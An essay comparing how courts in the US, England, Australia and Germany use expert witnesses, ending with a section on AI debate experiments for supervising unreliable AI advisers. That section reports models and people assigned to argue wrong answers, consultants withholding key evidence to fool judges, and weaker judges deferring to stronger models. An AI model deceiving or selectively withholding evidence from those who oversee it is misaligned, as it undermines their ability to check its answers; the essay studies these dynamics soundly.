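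The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that Congress had asked to study the implants, published its review in 1999. Its 13 members examined a wider range of problems than the panel had, and were more concerned about ruptures and repeat operations. They agreed with the panel about the diseases in the lawsuits, as a British review group had in 1998. But the three groups had read many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be. The Institute also noted that science can never completely exclude a link.

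Some of those studies were too small to reveal much about rare diseases. *Systemic Sclerosis and Silicone Breast Implant*, a 2014 review, describes an Australian comparison in which four of 251 women with scleroderma (1.59%) had implants, as did five of 289 women without it (1.73%).

Later evidence is less favourable to implants. *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders* describes a study by Watad and colleagues that compared 24,652 women with silicone implants to 98,604 similar women without them. Those with implants were 45% more likely to have been diagnosed with at least one autoimmune or rheumatic disorder, with a plausible range of 21% to 73%. Women with implants might see doctors more often and so receive more diagnoses, but the panel's conclusion now looks less secure than it did in 1998.

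The result in court would probably be the same. Even if implants caused the whole 45% increase, they would be responsible for only about 31% of the illnesses among women who had them (0.45 ÷ 1.45). At the top of the range the figure is 42%, still below the 50% that "more likely than not" requires a claim to exceed. A woman would need other evidence that implants had caused her own illness.

Researchers have not settled whether breast implants cause disease. Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla (2024), in *Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation*, call the link contentious. Many doctors now use the name "breast implant illness" for the symptoms that lawyers once called atypical disease. *Breast Implant Illness*, a 2025 review, notes that 70% of reported cases involved silicone implants and considers this consistent with the theory that silicone provokes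 the immune system. But that figure means little unless we know what share of all implants are silicone. In *Associations Between Breast Implant Characteristics, Autoimmune Disease History, and Post-augmentation Symptom Reporting*, a 2025 survey of Puerto Rican women, symptoms did not differ significantly between women with silicone implants and women with saline ones. This doesn't rule out silicone as a cause, because saline implants also have silicone shells.

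### Why judges have seldom repeated it

The national panel was expensive, but it could serve thousands of cases at once.

| | Oregon advisers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | about 70 | about 27,000 |
| Time from first search to last duty | about 4 months | about 3 years |
| Selecting and paying the experts | $76,000 | $940,000 |
| Lawyers for the experts | none | $1,158,000 |
| Editing the video, to December 2000 | none | $165,000 |
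| Cost per lawsuit | about $1,090 | about $84 |

If every 70 lawsuits had needed a panel like the one in Oregon, the courts would have needed 386 panels at a total cost of about $29 million, and some would probably have contradicted others. A national panel made sense because every woman who claimed such a disease had to prove that silicone could cause it, and the federal judiciary paid $734,000 of the panel's bill for that reason. It refused to pay for Jones's advisers, partly because it did not want to encourage local panels.

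Few disputes raise the same scientific question in many cases, as the breast implant lawsuits did. In a malpractice case, for example, the experts disagree about how one doctor treated one patient, so a panel's answer would be of no use in the next trial. Pointer also needed a panel partly because he would not make a single ruling for all the cases on which experts could testify. A judge who is willing to make that ruling may be able to dispose of weak claims without appointing any experts.

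A lawyer for the manufacturers predicted in Business Insurance's *JUDGE CONVENES MEDICAL PANEL TO ASSESS BREAST IMPLANT CLAIMS PART 22* (1997) that courts would consider neutral experts more often. Panel members later urged judges to use such panels more. Hooper and colleagues praised the quality of the panel's work but advised judges to appoint a panel only in extraordinary cases. They suggested that a single neutral expert would often be enough.

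The panel also took more than two years to report, although the selectors had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year. Most members thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish in one year. In March 2001, almost two years after the filming, the video was still not ready for use in court, and most of the cases it was meant for had settled.

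## England, Australia and Germany: other ways to hire and hear experts

American judges treat appointing a neutral expert as an extraordinary step, but German civil judges appoint one whenever they need technical advice. English judges can make the two sides share an expert. Australian courts and tribunals often let each side hire its own and then question the experts together. Judges decide almost all civil cases in these countries, so none of the three methods has to be suitable for a jury trial.

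### England: one expert for both sides

In the mid-1990s Lord Woolf, a senior English judge, reviewed the civil courts. He wrote in 1995 that experts had once been truly independent but were now "in practice hired guns" who wrote reports to conceal whatever might hurt the client. Downes (2006), in *The Use of Expert Witnesses in Court and International Arbitration Processes*, remarks that Jessel had said much the same more than a century earlier. Woolf's final report in 1996 criticised the growth of a "litigation support industry", according to Edmond (2009) in *Merton and the Hot Tub*, a critical study of later Australian reforms.

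New Civil Procedure Rules took effect in England in 1999. Part 35 gives every expert a duty to help the court, which overrides any duty to the client who pays. This may restrain an expert who is tempted to slant an opinion on purpose. It can do little about adversarial allegiance, because an expert who doesn't notice that she is favouring the side that hired her will think she is already obeying the rule.

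Part 35 also lets a judge order the parties to use a single joint expert. If the two sides can't agree on one, the judge can choose from a list they supply or find someone another way. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other, and both are liable for the fee. Lawyers will presumably reject anyone known to favour their opponent, so the expert chosen should be someone whose conclusion neither side can predict.

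English judges also decide whether the parties may call experts at all. Since April 2013, a party who wants to call one has had to tell the judge which issues the expert will address and what the evidence will cost. David Grant, a judge in Birmingham, thought this had made courts much more alert to what experts were needed for. *Concurrent Expert Evidence and ‘Hot-Tubbing’ in English Litigation since the ‘Jackson Reforms’* (2016), a review by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, adds that early attention to the issues prompts judges to consider a joint expert.

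A party who dislikes the joint report can send the expert written questions. If the answers don't settle the matter, the party can ask the judge for permission to consult another expert. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), Woolf himself held that in a substantial case the joint report is only a first step, and that a judge should normally let a party seek a second opinion if its reasons are not fanciful. A party with a lot to lose can therefore often avoid relying on the joint expert by paying for another. When little money is at stake, the party may be limited to written questions.

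### Whether one opinion is enough

Downes, then president of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, thought single experts were rarely appropriate. He recalled a retired judge's account of a trial over whether a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in a patient's lungs. Of two experts who looked at the same X-ray, one said it obviously showed the substance and the other saw only normal variation. The retired judge asked what a judge was supposed to do with that. Downes thought the judge should certainly not ask a single expert to decide, because that expert might be either of the two, and the choice of expert would then decide the case.

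Experts can disagree honestly for many reasons. They may belong to different schools of thought, have worked in different settings, or have heard different accounts of the facts. Downes argued that a judge with only one opinion has nothing to test it against. He accepted that a single expert might be enough for a task like measuring the background noise at a building site. But the parties seldom dispute such a measurement unless the instrument was faulty. They are more likely to argue about how noisy the finished building will be, and Downes wanted several opinions on that question.

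His argument depends on the judge being good at telling which expert is right. Suppose 70% of radiologists would read the X-ray correctly. A joint expert picked at random will be right 70% of the time. If each side finds a radiologist who supports it, one of the two will be right, but the judge will do better than the joint expert only if she picks the right one more than 70% of the time. If the profession is evenly split, two experts are better than one as long as the judge has any skill at choosing between them. If 90% of radiologists would get it right, she has to choose correctly more than 90% of the time. Judges who could not tell sound research from flawed research in the experiments would struggle to do that.

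Downes might reply that parties don't fight hopeless cases, so specialists usually do genuinely disagree about the disputes that reach a hearing. After 32 years as a barrister and four as a judge, he believed that very few experts deliberately shaped their evidence to suit a client. Even if that is true, lawyers can look for honest experts whose views suit their case, and so present the judge with a dispute that hardly exists outside the courtroom.

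### An expert who gave ground

English judges still let each side call its own expert in many cases. The experts exchange reports, meet, and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree on and why. Grant called this statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". It can also ruin a client's case, as it did Paul Jones's.

Jones was hurt in a road accident in 2001. His solicitors hired Sue Kaney, a clinical psychologist, who first thought he had post-traumatic stress disorder. A psychiatrist working for the other side's insurers thought he was exaggerating his injuries. The two experts discussed the case in November 2005, and Kaney then signed a joint statement agreeing that Jones had only an adjustment reaction, a less serious diagnosis, and that he had been "very deceptive and deceitful" in describing his symptoms.

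When the solicitors asked why she had changed her mind, she allegedly replied that she had felt under pressure to agree to the wording. She still believed that Jones had the disorder, and thought he had been evasive rather than deceptive. Jones settled his claim for considerably less than he had hoped and sued her for negligence.

English law had protected witnesses from such lawsuits for more than 400 years. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), the UK Supreme Court removed that protection from experts by five votes to two. The court decided that Jones could sue, but not whether Kaney had been careless.

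The judges disagreed about how experts would respond. Lord Brown, in the majority, expected them to take more care not to overstate their first opinions. Lady Hale, who dissented, feared that they would become more likely to confirm an earlier opinion than to change it. Both could be right, since experts could start with more modest opinions and then defend them more stubbornly. Lord Kerr thought that an expert who honestly adopted a new but tenable view had nothing to fear. Lord Phillips pointed out that barristers, who also owe duties to both client and court, had lost their own immunity without neglecting their duty to the court. Judges on both sides admitted that they had no evidence on whether the threat of being sued would deter experts from testifying.

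The ruling lets an expert's client sue her, but not the client's opponent. The client may claim compensation if she gives way too easily, but an opponent who loses because she refuses to admit an obvious mistake has no claim against her. Clients can also sue an expert who encouraged them to fight a hopeless case, so the risk of being sued doesn't always encourage stubbornness. At the meeting itself, though, the expert has more to fear from conceding too much than too little.

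### Australia: questioning the experts together

Australian judges share Woolf's worries. Edmond describes a survey from about 2000 in which they named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence. Months could also pass between the testimony of one side's expert and that of the other, so a judge might have to compare the witness she was hearing with one she half remembered.

Their main remedy is concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The method grew out of experiments in the 1970s, but most of the courts that use it adopted it formally only in the 2000s. Downes used it in 2005 to hear a challenge to plans by the Melbourne and Sydney zoos to import eight Asian elephants. Sixteen experts gave evidence. Some had spent their careers in zoos and others had studied animals in the wild, and one of the lawyers spoke of a "great degree of polarisation". The tribunal proceeded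 as follows:

1. Each expert wrote a separate report.
2. The experts met to find out where they agreed and disagreed, and wrote this down. Australian courts usually keep lawyers out of these meetings.
3. At the hearing, up to four experts gave evidence at once. Each began by outlining her views on the points still in dispute.
4. The experts commented on each other's evidence and asked each other questions. Members of the tribunal joined in when they wanted to.
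5. Lawyers for the three parties then questioned any of the experts, including their own.

Two of the experts lived in different parts of Britain and could confer only by telephone. One was head of wildlife at the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, and the other ran an association of zoos. They still produced several pages of agreed and disputed points. They agreed about the uses and limits of two important research reports, but not about the benefits of importing elephants. The tribunal heard all 16 experts in four days.

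This procedure fixes a weakness in ordinary cross-examination, where the lawyer asking the questions is not an expert. In the solvent case, the company's toxicologist could ask the woman's toxicologist directly why she had left out nine of the twelve studies, and could reply at once if the answer was poor. Edmond, who is sceptical of many claims made for the method, accepts that it should help judges understand the evidence as long as lawyers can still cross-examine vigorously.

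### What the users thought

Downes believed his tribunal was the only one to have scientifically evaluated any way of taking evidence. Its study ended in November 2005. According to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal's *30 Years of Review by the AAT* (2006), staff in New South Wales considered nearly 200 cases for concurrent evidence and used it in almost 50. All but one of those were claims by injured workers or military veterans, with doctors as the experts. The tribunal concluded that the method had significant benefits for its decisions and did not lengthen most hearings. Its members, the lawyers and the experts were generally satisfied with it.

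These were ordinary medical disputes, in which critics say that the same doctors always appear for the same side, so the result is more useful than a success with elephants. But the tribunal had picked about one case in four as suitable, and satisfied participants can't tell us whether it reached the right decision more often. (A new body, the Administrative Review Tribunal, replaced it in October 2024.)

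England tried concurrent evidence in Manchester from 2010, on the advice of Sir Rupert Jackson, an appeal judge who had reviewed the cost of lawsuits. He later described it as a gift from Australia in the subtitle of his lecture *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2016). The experiment showed little, because only three of its cases had reached trial when a researcher reported on it. According to the Solicitors Journal, experts and lawyers gave it mixed reviews. England still added the method to its court rules in April 2013.

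For its 2016 review, the Civil Justice Council sent questionnaires to about 50 judges and advertised others to lawyers and experts. It received replies from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts. The table shows the percentage of each group who thought concurrent evidence had each benefit.

| Benefit | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved time at the trial | 100% | 56% | 73% |
| Improved the quality of expert evidence | 83% | 84% | 60% |
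| Helped the court decide disputed points | 100% | 94% | 71% |
| Saved the parties money | 33% | 28% | 45% |

The judges' figures come from only 14 replies, so 83% must mean five judges out of six or ten out of twelve. The council was also looking for people who had used the method, and judges who dislike it can usually avoid ordering it.

Estimates of the time saved come mostly from judges guessing how long a hearing would otherwise have taken. A judge in a family case thought the method had cut two days to four hours. In *Streetmap v Google*, a competition case, the judge thought one day with the economists had replaced two. Even if these guesses were far off, the method would still have saved some hearing time, but it moved part of the work to the judge's preparation. A judge who leads the questioning must master the reports beforehand, and one compared this to preparing a cross-examination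 of every expert. Another admitted that he usually had time only to "skim read" them. This may help explain why most people thought the method shortened trials but few thought it saved money.

The council also asked the experts whether they gave evidence more neutrally this way. Of those who replied, 44% said yes and 42% said no. This is weak support for the claim that hired experts are less partisan when they sit beside a colleague, especially since experts have an obvious reason to say they behave well.

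None of these questions measured accuracy. Researchers could measure it by giving pairs of experts a problem with a known answer, as Boudreau and McCubbins did with mathematics, and assigning some pairs to testify together and others separately. They could then compare how often the judges in each group were right.

### The more confident expert

Some of the English experts thought the loudest of them had an advantage. One wrote that it was almost "who dominates wins", and another that the method "suits a confident expert". A third had watched a witness defer to a more senior colleague. Alex Gunning, a barrister with long experience of the method in private arbitrations, was less worried. He argued that lawyers already choose experts who can stand up to cross-examination, and that one who would give way to a colleague would also do so when questioned by a hostile lawyer.

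Gunning may be right about weak experts, but when experts testify together, an assertive one can dominate a timid one for the rest of the day, which a cross-examining lawyer can't do. The judge can limit the problem by asking both experts the same questions and changing who answers first. Three quarters of the lawyers said that the judge had alternated the order, but only 39% of the experts did. About 35% of the experts learned on the day of the hearing that they would be testifying together, one of them five minutes beforehand.

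The council advised against using concurrent evidence when one side seriously challenges an expert's competence, independence or honesty. It thought lawyers should handle such challenges by ordinary cross-examination, and that the judge could still hear the experts together on other points. This advice makes sense, but it means that concurrent evidence is least suitable for exposing a hired gun. A few lawyers also thought that informal discussion made it harder for judges to spot an expert whom lawyers had coached.

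Edmond doubts that the method makes experts any less partisan. He points out that opposing experts have long sat in court listening to each other, and asks why moving them a few yards closer should change how they behave. He thinks judges idealise scientists as disinterested people who correct one another. In a study from the early 1970s, some of the most eminent scientists working on NASA projects were secretive, resented criticism and clung to pet theories despite contrary evidence. Leading medical journals don't trust peer review to remove bias, and require authors to declare their sponsors and register clinical trials in advance.

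He also thinks that how lawyers choose experts matters more than how courts question them. If a lawyer can't attend the experts' meeting, she has more reason to pick someone who won't make concessions there. The reform could therefore favour the experienced professional witnesses whom Woolf disliked. In the Australian case *Perpetual Trustees v Ford*, the judge wrote that hearing the experts together had only shown that they were unlikely to agree on important points.

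Agreement can be misleading too. When two experts agree at a private meeting, they avoid a hostile cross-examination and still collect their fees. In Edmond's example, three neurosurgeons may also share an interest in protecting their profession. Once experts have signed a joint statement, the parties will find it hard to reopen anything in it.

Another problem is that agreement is strong evidence only if the experts formed their opinions separately. Suppose each expert alone would be wrong 20% of the time. If the junior one always defers to the senior one, they will always agree but still be wrong 20% of the time. A judge should therefore compare the joint statement with the experts' original reports. If one expert's opinion changed a lot without explanation, as Kaney's apparently did, the agreement adds little to the other's opinion.

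The English rules now mention several versions of the method. The committee in charge of the rules called its changes "not as radical" as the council's proposals, according to Litigation Futures' *Rule committee takes ‘softly, softly’ approach to expanding approach to hot-tubbing* (2017). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New provisions for concurrent expert evidence or hot tubbing* (2017) explains that the committee used the term "concurrent expert evidence" only for hot-tubbing, while the council had also used it for hearing the experts one after another on each issue. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, describe the changes as an attempt to steer courts towards judge-led questioning.

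Even in Australia, many lawyers encounter concurrent evidence only occasionally. In KordaMentha's *Concurrent Evidence Practices Survey* (2021) of Australian judges, lawyers and experts, over 60% of respondents had taken part in fewer than ten cases with concurrent evidence, although most had spent more than 15 years in their jobs.

### Germany: the judge's own expert

Under the German Code of Civil Procedure, the judge chooses the expert unless the parties agree on someone, in which case the judge must accept their choice. Either party can challenge the expert for bias on the same grounds it could use to challenge the judge. The parties can also comment on the report and ask to question the expert at a hearing. If the report is inadequate, the judge can order another.

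A party may also hire its own expert. The court treats that expert's report as part of the party's argument, not as expert evidence, though the judge must deal with any serious contradictions between it and the court-appointed expert's report. This partly answers Downes's objection, because a party who can afford an expert can give the judge a second opinion to test the official one against, but a party who can't has only its lawyer's objections.

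Lawyers can't shop for a court-appointed expert, and she has no client to please. In an American experiment described on Grantome, a database of research grants, experts working for the prosecution judged a defendant more responsible for a crime than experts working for the defence did. Among court-appointed experts, a previous leaning towards either side made no difference to the ratings. In Otzipka and Volbert's German experiment, court-appointed psychologists fell between the two sides in the evidence they stressed.

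But an expert who works regularly for the courts has an incentive to please them. In a 2014 survey by Benedikt Jordan and Ursula Gresser, some German experts reported that a court had signalled the answer it expected when it commissioned a report. Suppose that an expert writes 20 reports a year for the same court at €3,000 each, and that an unwelcome conclusion would create a 10% chance of losing all of that work. The expected cost is €6,000 in the first year alone, twice the fee for the report. She can feel this pressure without being threatened if she notices which of her colleagues the court stops hiring.

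This pressure favours the judge's first impression. It need not favour plaintiffs or defendants, as a lawyer's fee does, because a judge usually has no stake in who wins. Suppose that the judge's first impression is right 60% of the time and that an independent expert is right 80% of the time. If the expert repeats the judge's view in one case out of four, her accuracy falls to 75% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6). The judge will also be more confident than she should be, because she will mistake a repetition of her own view for independent support. Otzipka and Volbert could not detect a pull towards the judge's view, because the court in their experiment mentioned points on both sides.

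Experts' deference to judges is also hard to detect in court records. American judges who appointed an expert nearly always reported an outcome that matched the expert's advice, which looks like the judge deferring to the expert. But where experts depend on the court for work, the same pattern could arise because the expert deferred to the judge.

### A judge with less reason to study

Even an expert who is entirely honest may change how hard the judge works. Lambert and Oytana (2019), in *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts*, built an economic model in which each can leave some of the effort to the other. Suppose that the expert finds the answer with probability *e*, and that the judge then decides correctly with probability *m*. If the expert finds nothing, the judge falls back on her own study of the case, which leads her to the right decision with probability *j*. Her overall chance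 of being right is

*em* + (1 − *e*)*j*.

If a judge who skims the file is right half the time and one who studies it is right 70% of the time, studying raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when there is no expert. With an expert who finds the answer 80% of the time, the judge's own work matters in only one case out of five, so studying raises accuracy by 4 points. A busy judge may decide that studying the file is no longer worth the effort.

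The expert faces a similar temptation. If *m* is 95%, finding the answer improves the decision by 45 points when the judge has skimmed the file, but by only 25 when she has studied it. An expert who cares about the right result will therefore work less for a diligent judge. In Lambert and Oytana's model, the expert also has a reputation to protect, so the expert does some work whatever the judge does.

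They concluded that judges will generally put in less effort than would be best for society, and may appoint experts too often. They suggested making appointments depend on how complex the case is. The American judges who reserved Rule 706 for extraordinary cases followed a strict version of this approach, though mostly for other reasons.

The model probably understates the harm from a lazy judge. In the model, the judge's own study doesn't affect the result once the expert has reached an answer, so a judge can't catch the expert's mistake by reading the file closely. In a real German case, that close reading may be the main protection for a party that can't afford its own expert.

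### Who can punish a bad expert

The three countries differ in who can sue an expert over a bad opinion, and in whose goodwill she needs to get more work.

| Expert | Who can sue | Whose goodwill brings more work |
|---|---|---|
| English expert hired by one side | The client, for negligence | One side's lawyers |
| English single joint expert | Probably either side, for negligence | Both sides' lawyers |
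| Australian expert hired by one side | Generally nobody | One side's lawyers |
| German expert appointed by the judge | Either side, but only for deliberate or grossly negligent errors | Judges |

Australian courts have not followed *Jones v Kaney* and rely mainly on codes of conduct. These require experts to put the court before the client, try to reach agreement, and disclose the limits of their opinions. Edmond found that judges had seldom disciplined experts for breaking these codes. He doubts that judges could tell an obstinate partisan from an expert with an unusual but sincere opinion.

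In Germany, a losing party can claim damages if the judgment relied on a report that the expert got wrong deliberately or through gross negligence. Unlike the English rule, this protects both sides equally, but it doesn't cover ordinary carelessness. A German court can also refuse to pay for a report it can't use.

All these penalties are harder to enforce than Boudreau and McCubbins's fines for lying. Before punishing an expert, a court usually has to ask another expert whether the first one was wrong. But a lawyer can stop hiring an expert for being too candid, and a German judge can stop appointing one for being too independent, without proving an error or giving a reason. The English joint expert has the best incentive of the four because she has to remain acceptable to lawyers on both sides, though that may also tempt her to split the difference when one side is right.

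## Experiments with opposing AI advisers and non-expert judges

Courts that changed how they hear experts could ask people whether they liked the change, but could seldom measure whether judges were right more often. Researchers who study AI advisers can measure this because they use questions with known answers. Most of their experiments compare debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong about half the time. The judge in these experiments knows less than the advisers and may be a member of the public or a weaker AI model.

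### One round of a debate

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the comparison that later researchers adopted. In their main experiment people played the advisers, as stand-ins for more capable AI systems of the future. The questions were about science fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters each. The advisers could read the story. The judge saw only the question and two possible answers, one of them right, and almost always began close to 50–50. A debate then went as follows:

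1. The judge wrote down how likely she thought each answer was.
2. Each adviser wrote an opening statement of up to 750 characters without seeing the other's. Up to 250 of these could be quotations from the story.
3. The website highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that nobody had invented them.
4. The judge asked questions or explained her doubts, and revised her probabilities, which the advisers could see.
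5. She then ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to her score for another round, in which the advisers answered in turn. The website showed her both answers together, because the adviser defending the wrong answer often took longer to write.

Suppose the question is whether a ship's doctor sabotaged the engine. One adviser quotes the doctor saying he hopes the ship never lands, and the other quotes the next line, in which everybody laughs. The highlighting shows that both lines are in the story, but the judge would not know the first line was a joke without the second adviser. In the solvent case, similar software could confirm that the woman's three studies exist, but the company's expert would still have to mention the other nine.

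A consultancy followed the same steps with one adviser, who could write and quote twice as much.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, who took turns as advisers and judges. They also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, played the advisers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using a later version, GPT-4-Turbo. Their software drafted 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. It also checked each quotation against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only exact matches. The table shows how often human judges were right.

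| Advisers | No advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate made no difference with GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the adviser withheld the key evidence and the judge failed to extract it. When judges got a debate wrong, the honest adviser had often overlooked useful evidence.

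Consultancy worked less well than its accuracy suggests. Michael and colleagues also scored judges on their confidence, with a penalty for extra rounds. A judge who said "50%" at once and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 in consultancies with people, and the penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of the shortfall. The consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, but they were so sure of their wrong answers that they scored no better than if they had admitted they had no idea.

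Khan and colleagues also tested whether more skilful advocacy helps. With AI judges, more persuasive advisers made debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate. In debates, the adviser defending the right answer had an advantage that grew with skill. This is the result that most favours the traditional defence of the adversarial system. But Khan and colleagues warn that it depends on verified quotations, without which the adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

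These judges also had an easier task than Hand's jurors. The stories were in plain English, and anyone who read them could have answered the questions. The advisers only had to show the judge the right passages, whereas a juror may hear about every study and still not know how to interpret them.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with opinions

Jurors may also favour one side before the experts have finished. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions, COVID-19. From 650 candidates they recruited 68 judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

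GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, played the advisers and had relevant sources to cite. Each judge first said whether the claim was true and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which she could ask questions, she answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Debate: right before | Debate: right after | Consultancy: right before | Consultancy: right after |
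|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were correct about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that this advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics. But debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, and the difference between the two advantages was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

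Mainstream judges were easier than sceptics to talk out of a correct answer. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust scientific authorities also distrust a confident chatbot. A second adviser partly protected mainstream judges, who switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

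Debate also improved calibration, meaning how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, but worse after consultancies, scoring 0.335. In both procedures they were most overconfident when they said they were more than 80% sure.

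### Why consultancy is not a court-appointed expert

In these experiments, the researchers assign the consultant an answer to argue for, and half the time it is the wrong one. A court-appointed expert has no side and gives her own opinion, so the results don't show that hired experts are better than a neutral one. Consultancy is closer to a trial in which only one side calls an expert, as happens in about a quarter of American civil trials with experts.

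The COVID-19 figures give a rough idea of how good a single adviser would have to be to beat a debate. Judges ended up right in 84% of the consultancies where the adviser defended the right answer and 37% of those where it defended the wrong one. Suppose they would respond in the same way to an adviser who gives its own opinion and is right with probability *a*. Their chance of being right would be

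0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*).

This reaches debate's 70% when *a* is about 0.7. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time, and would do better still by always accepting its answer. The non-expert judges might treat a neutral adviser somewhat differently, since American judges often deferred to the experts they had appointed, while some mock jurors gave a neutral expert no extra weight.

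*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. Both hear from only one adviser, but the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time, and an ordinary chatbot does not. Whether the user should prefer a debate depends on how often the chatbot is right, which she may have no way of knowing.

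Michael and colleagues give a better reason not to rely on a neutral AI adviser. An AI system could investigate impartially only if it already sought the truth, and debate is meant to get true answers from systems that may not seek it. A judge who appoints a doctor as a neutral expert can at least check her reputation and ask who else has paid her.

None of these experiments compared debate with a single adviser told to be neutral. In the nearest comparison, the advisers chose their own positions.

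### When the judge has the same material

Debate has helped judges less when advisers have no secret documents to reveal. In two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, judges had 90 seconds to skim a story, and reading one or two rounds of argument afterward did not significantly improve their answers. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the advisers.

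*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported a better result with people. The advisers were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed. They had no text hidden from the judges and knew more only because of what the model had already learned. The 507 participants considered scientific and technical subjects on which about half of them held a mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Each adviser made three arguments of up to 100 words.

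Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), while in consultancies it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group began below 50%, so more than half of its gain could have come from people doubting their beliefs and guessing. The consultancy group started at about 50% and could not have gained this way. The percentages fit 53 right answers from 92 people after the debate, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment shows that debate can make people doubt a false belief, but gives weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth.

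Some participants discussed the debate in small groups before answering again. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so discussion did not help as it had in Salerno's mock juries. Combining the votes of people who had not discussed the debate worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident voters, the accuracy of the combined votes rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

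AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Without any planted beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. A small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the judge is moderately weaker than the advisers, but they didn't deliberately vary that gap.

### An adviser who is free to agree

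Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. One adviser, the proposer, argued for the answer it had worked out. A second, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree, which made it more like a neutral expert reviewing one party's report than a hired opponent. The comparison procedure had a proposer but no critic. Neither procedure required an adviser to defend an answer it had rejected.

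The researchers tried five pairs of models. In three, including one in which Claude Opus 4.6 advised Opus 4.5, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score averages performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. Judges in these three pairs scored within 3 points of the critic, so they could have done about as well by adopting its verdict.

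In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and made no difference to the judge's score. The judges also did less checking when they had a critic. Among correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, depending on the version of the procedure, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as treating the critic's remarks as testimony to summarise instead of claims to check. A judge with a court-appointed expert faces the same temptation in Lambert and Oytana's model.

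The benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument added nothing. A second adviser that only solved the problem and defended its own answer did not close the gap either, at least on the programming problems. These results partly support Downes, who wanted judges to hear several opinions, but they suggest that a second opinion is most useful when it examines the first.

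Advisers can also try to settle their differences before reporting to the judge, somewhat like English experts preparing a joint statement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this beat debate by 6.3 percentage points on average with the weakest AI judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger ones. A weak judge may find a reasoned agreement easier to follow than a debate, while a stronger one can learn from the disagreement. The comparison used only one pair of advisers.

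### Whether the better arguer wins

Debate can work only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood or the judge can tell when a clever adviser is defending the wrong side. Recent research on persuasion gives reason to worry that judges may not be able to tell.

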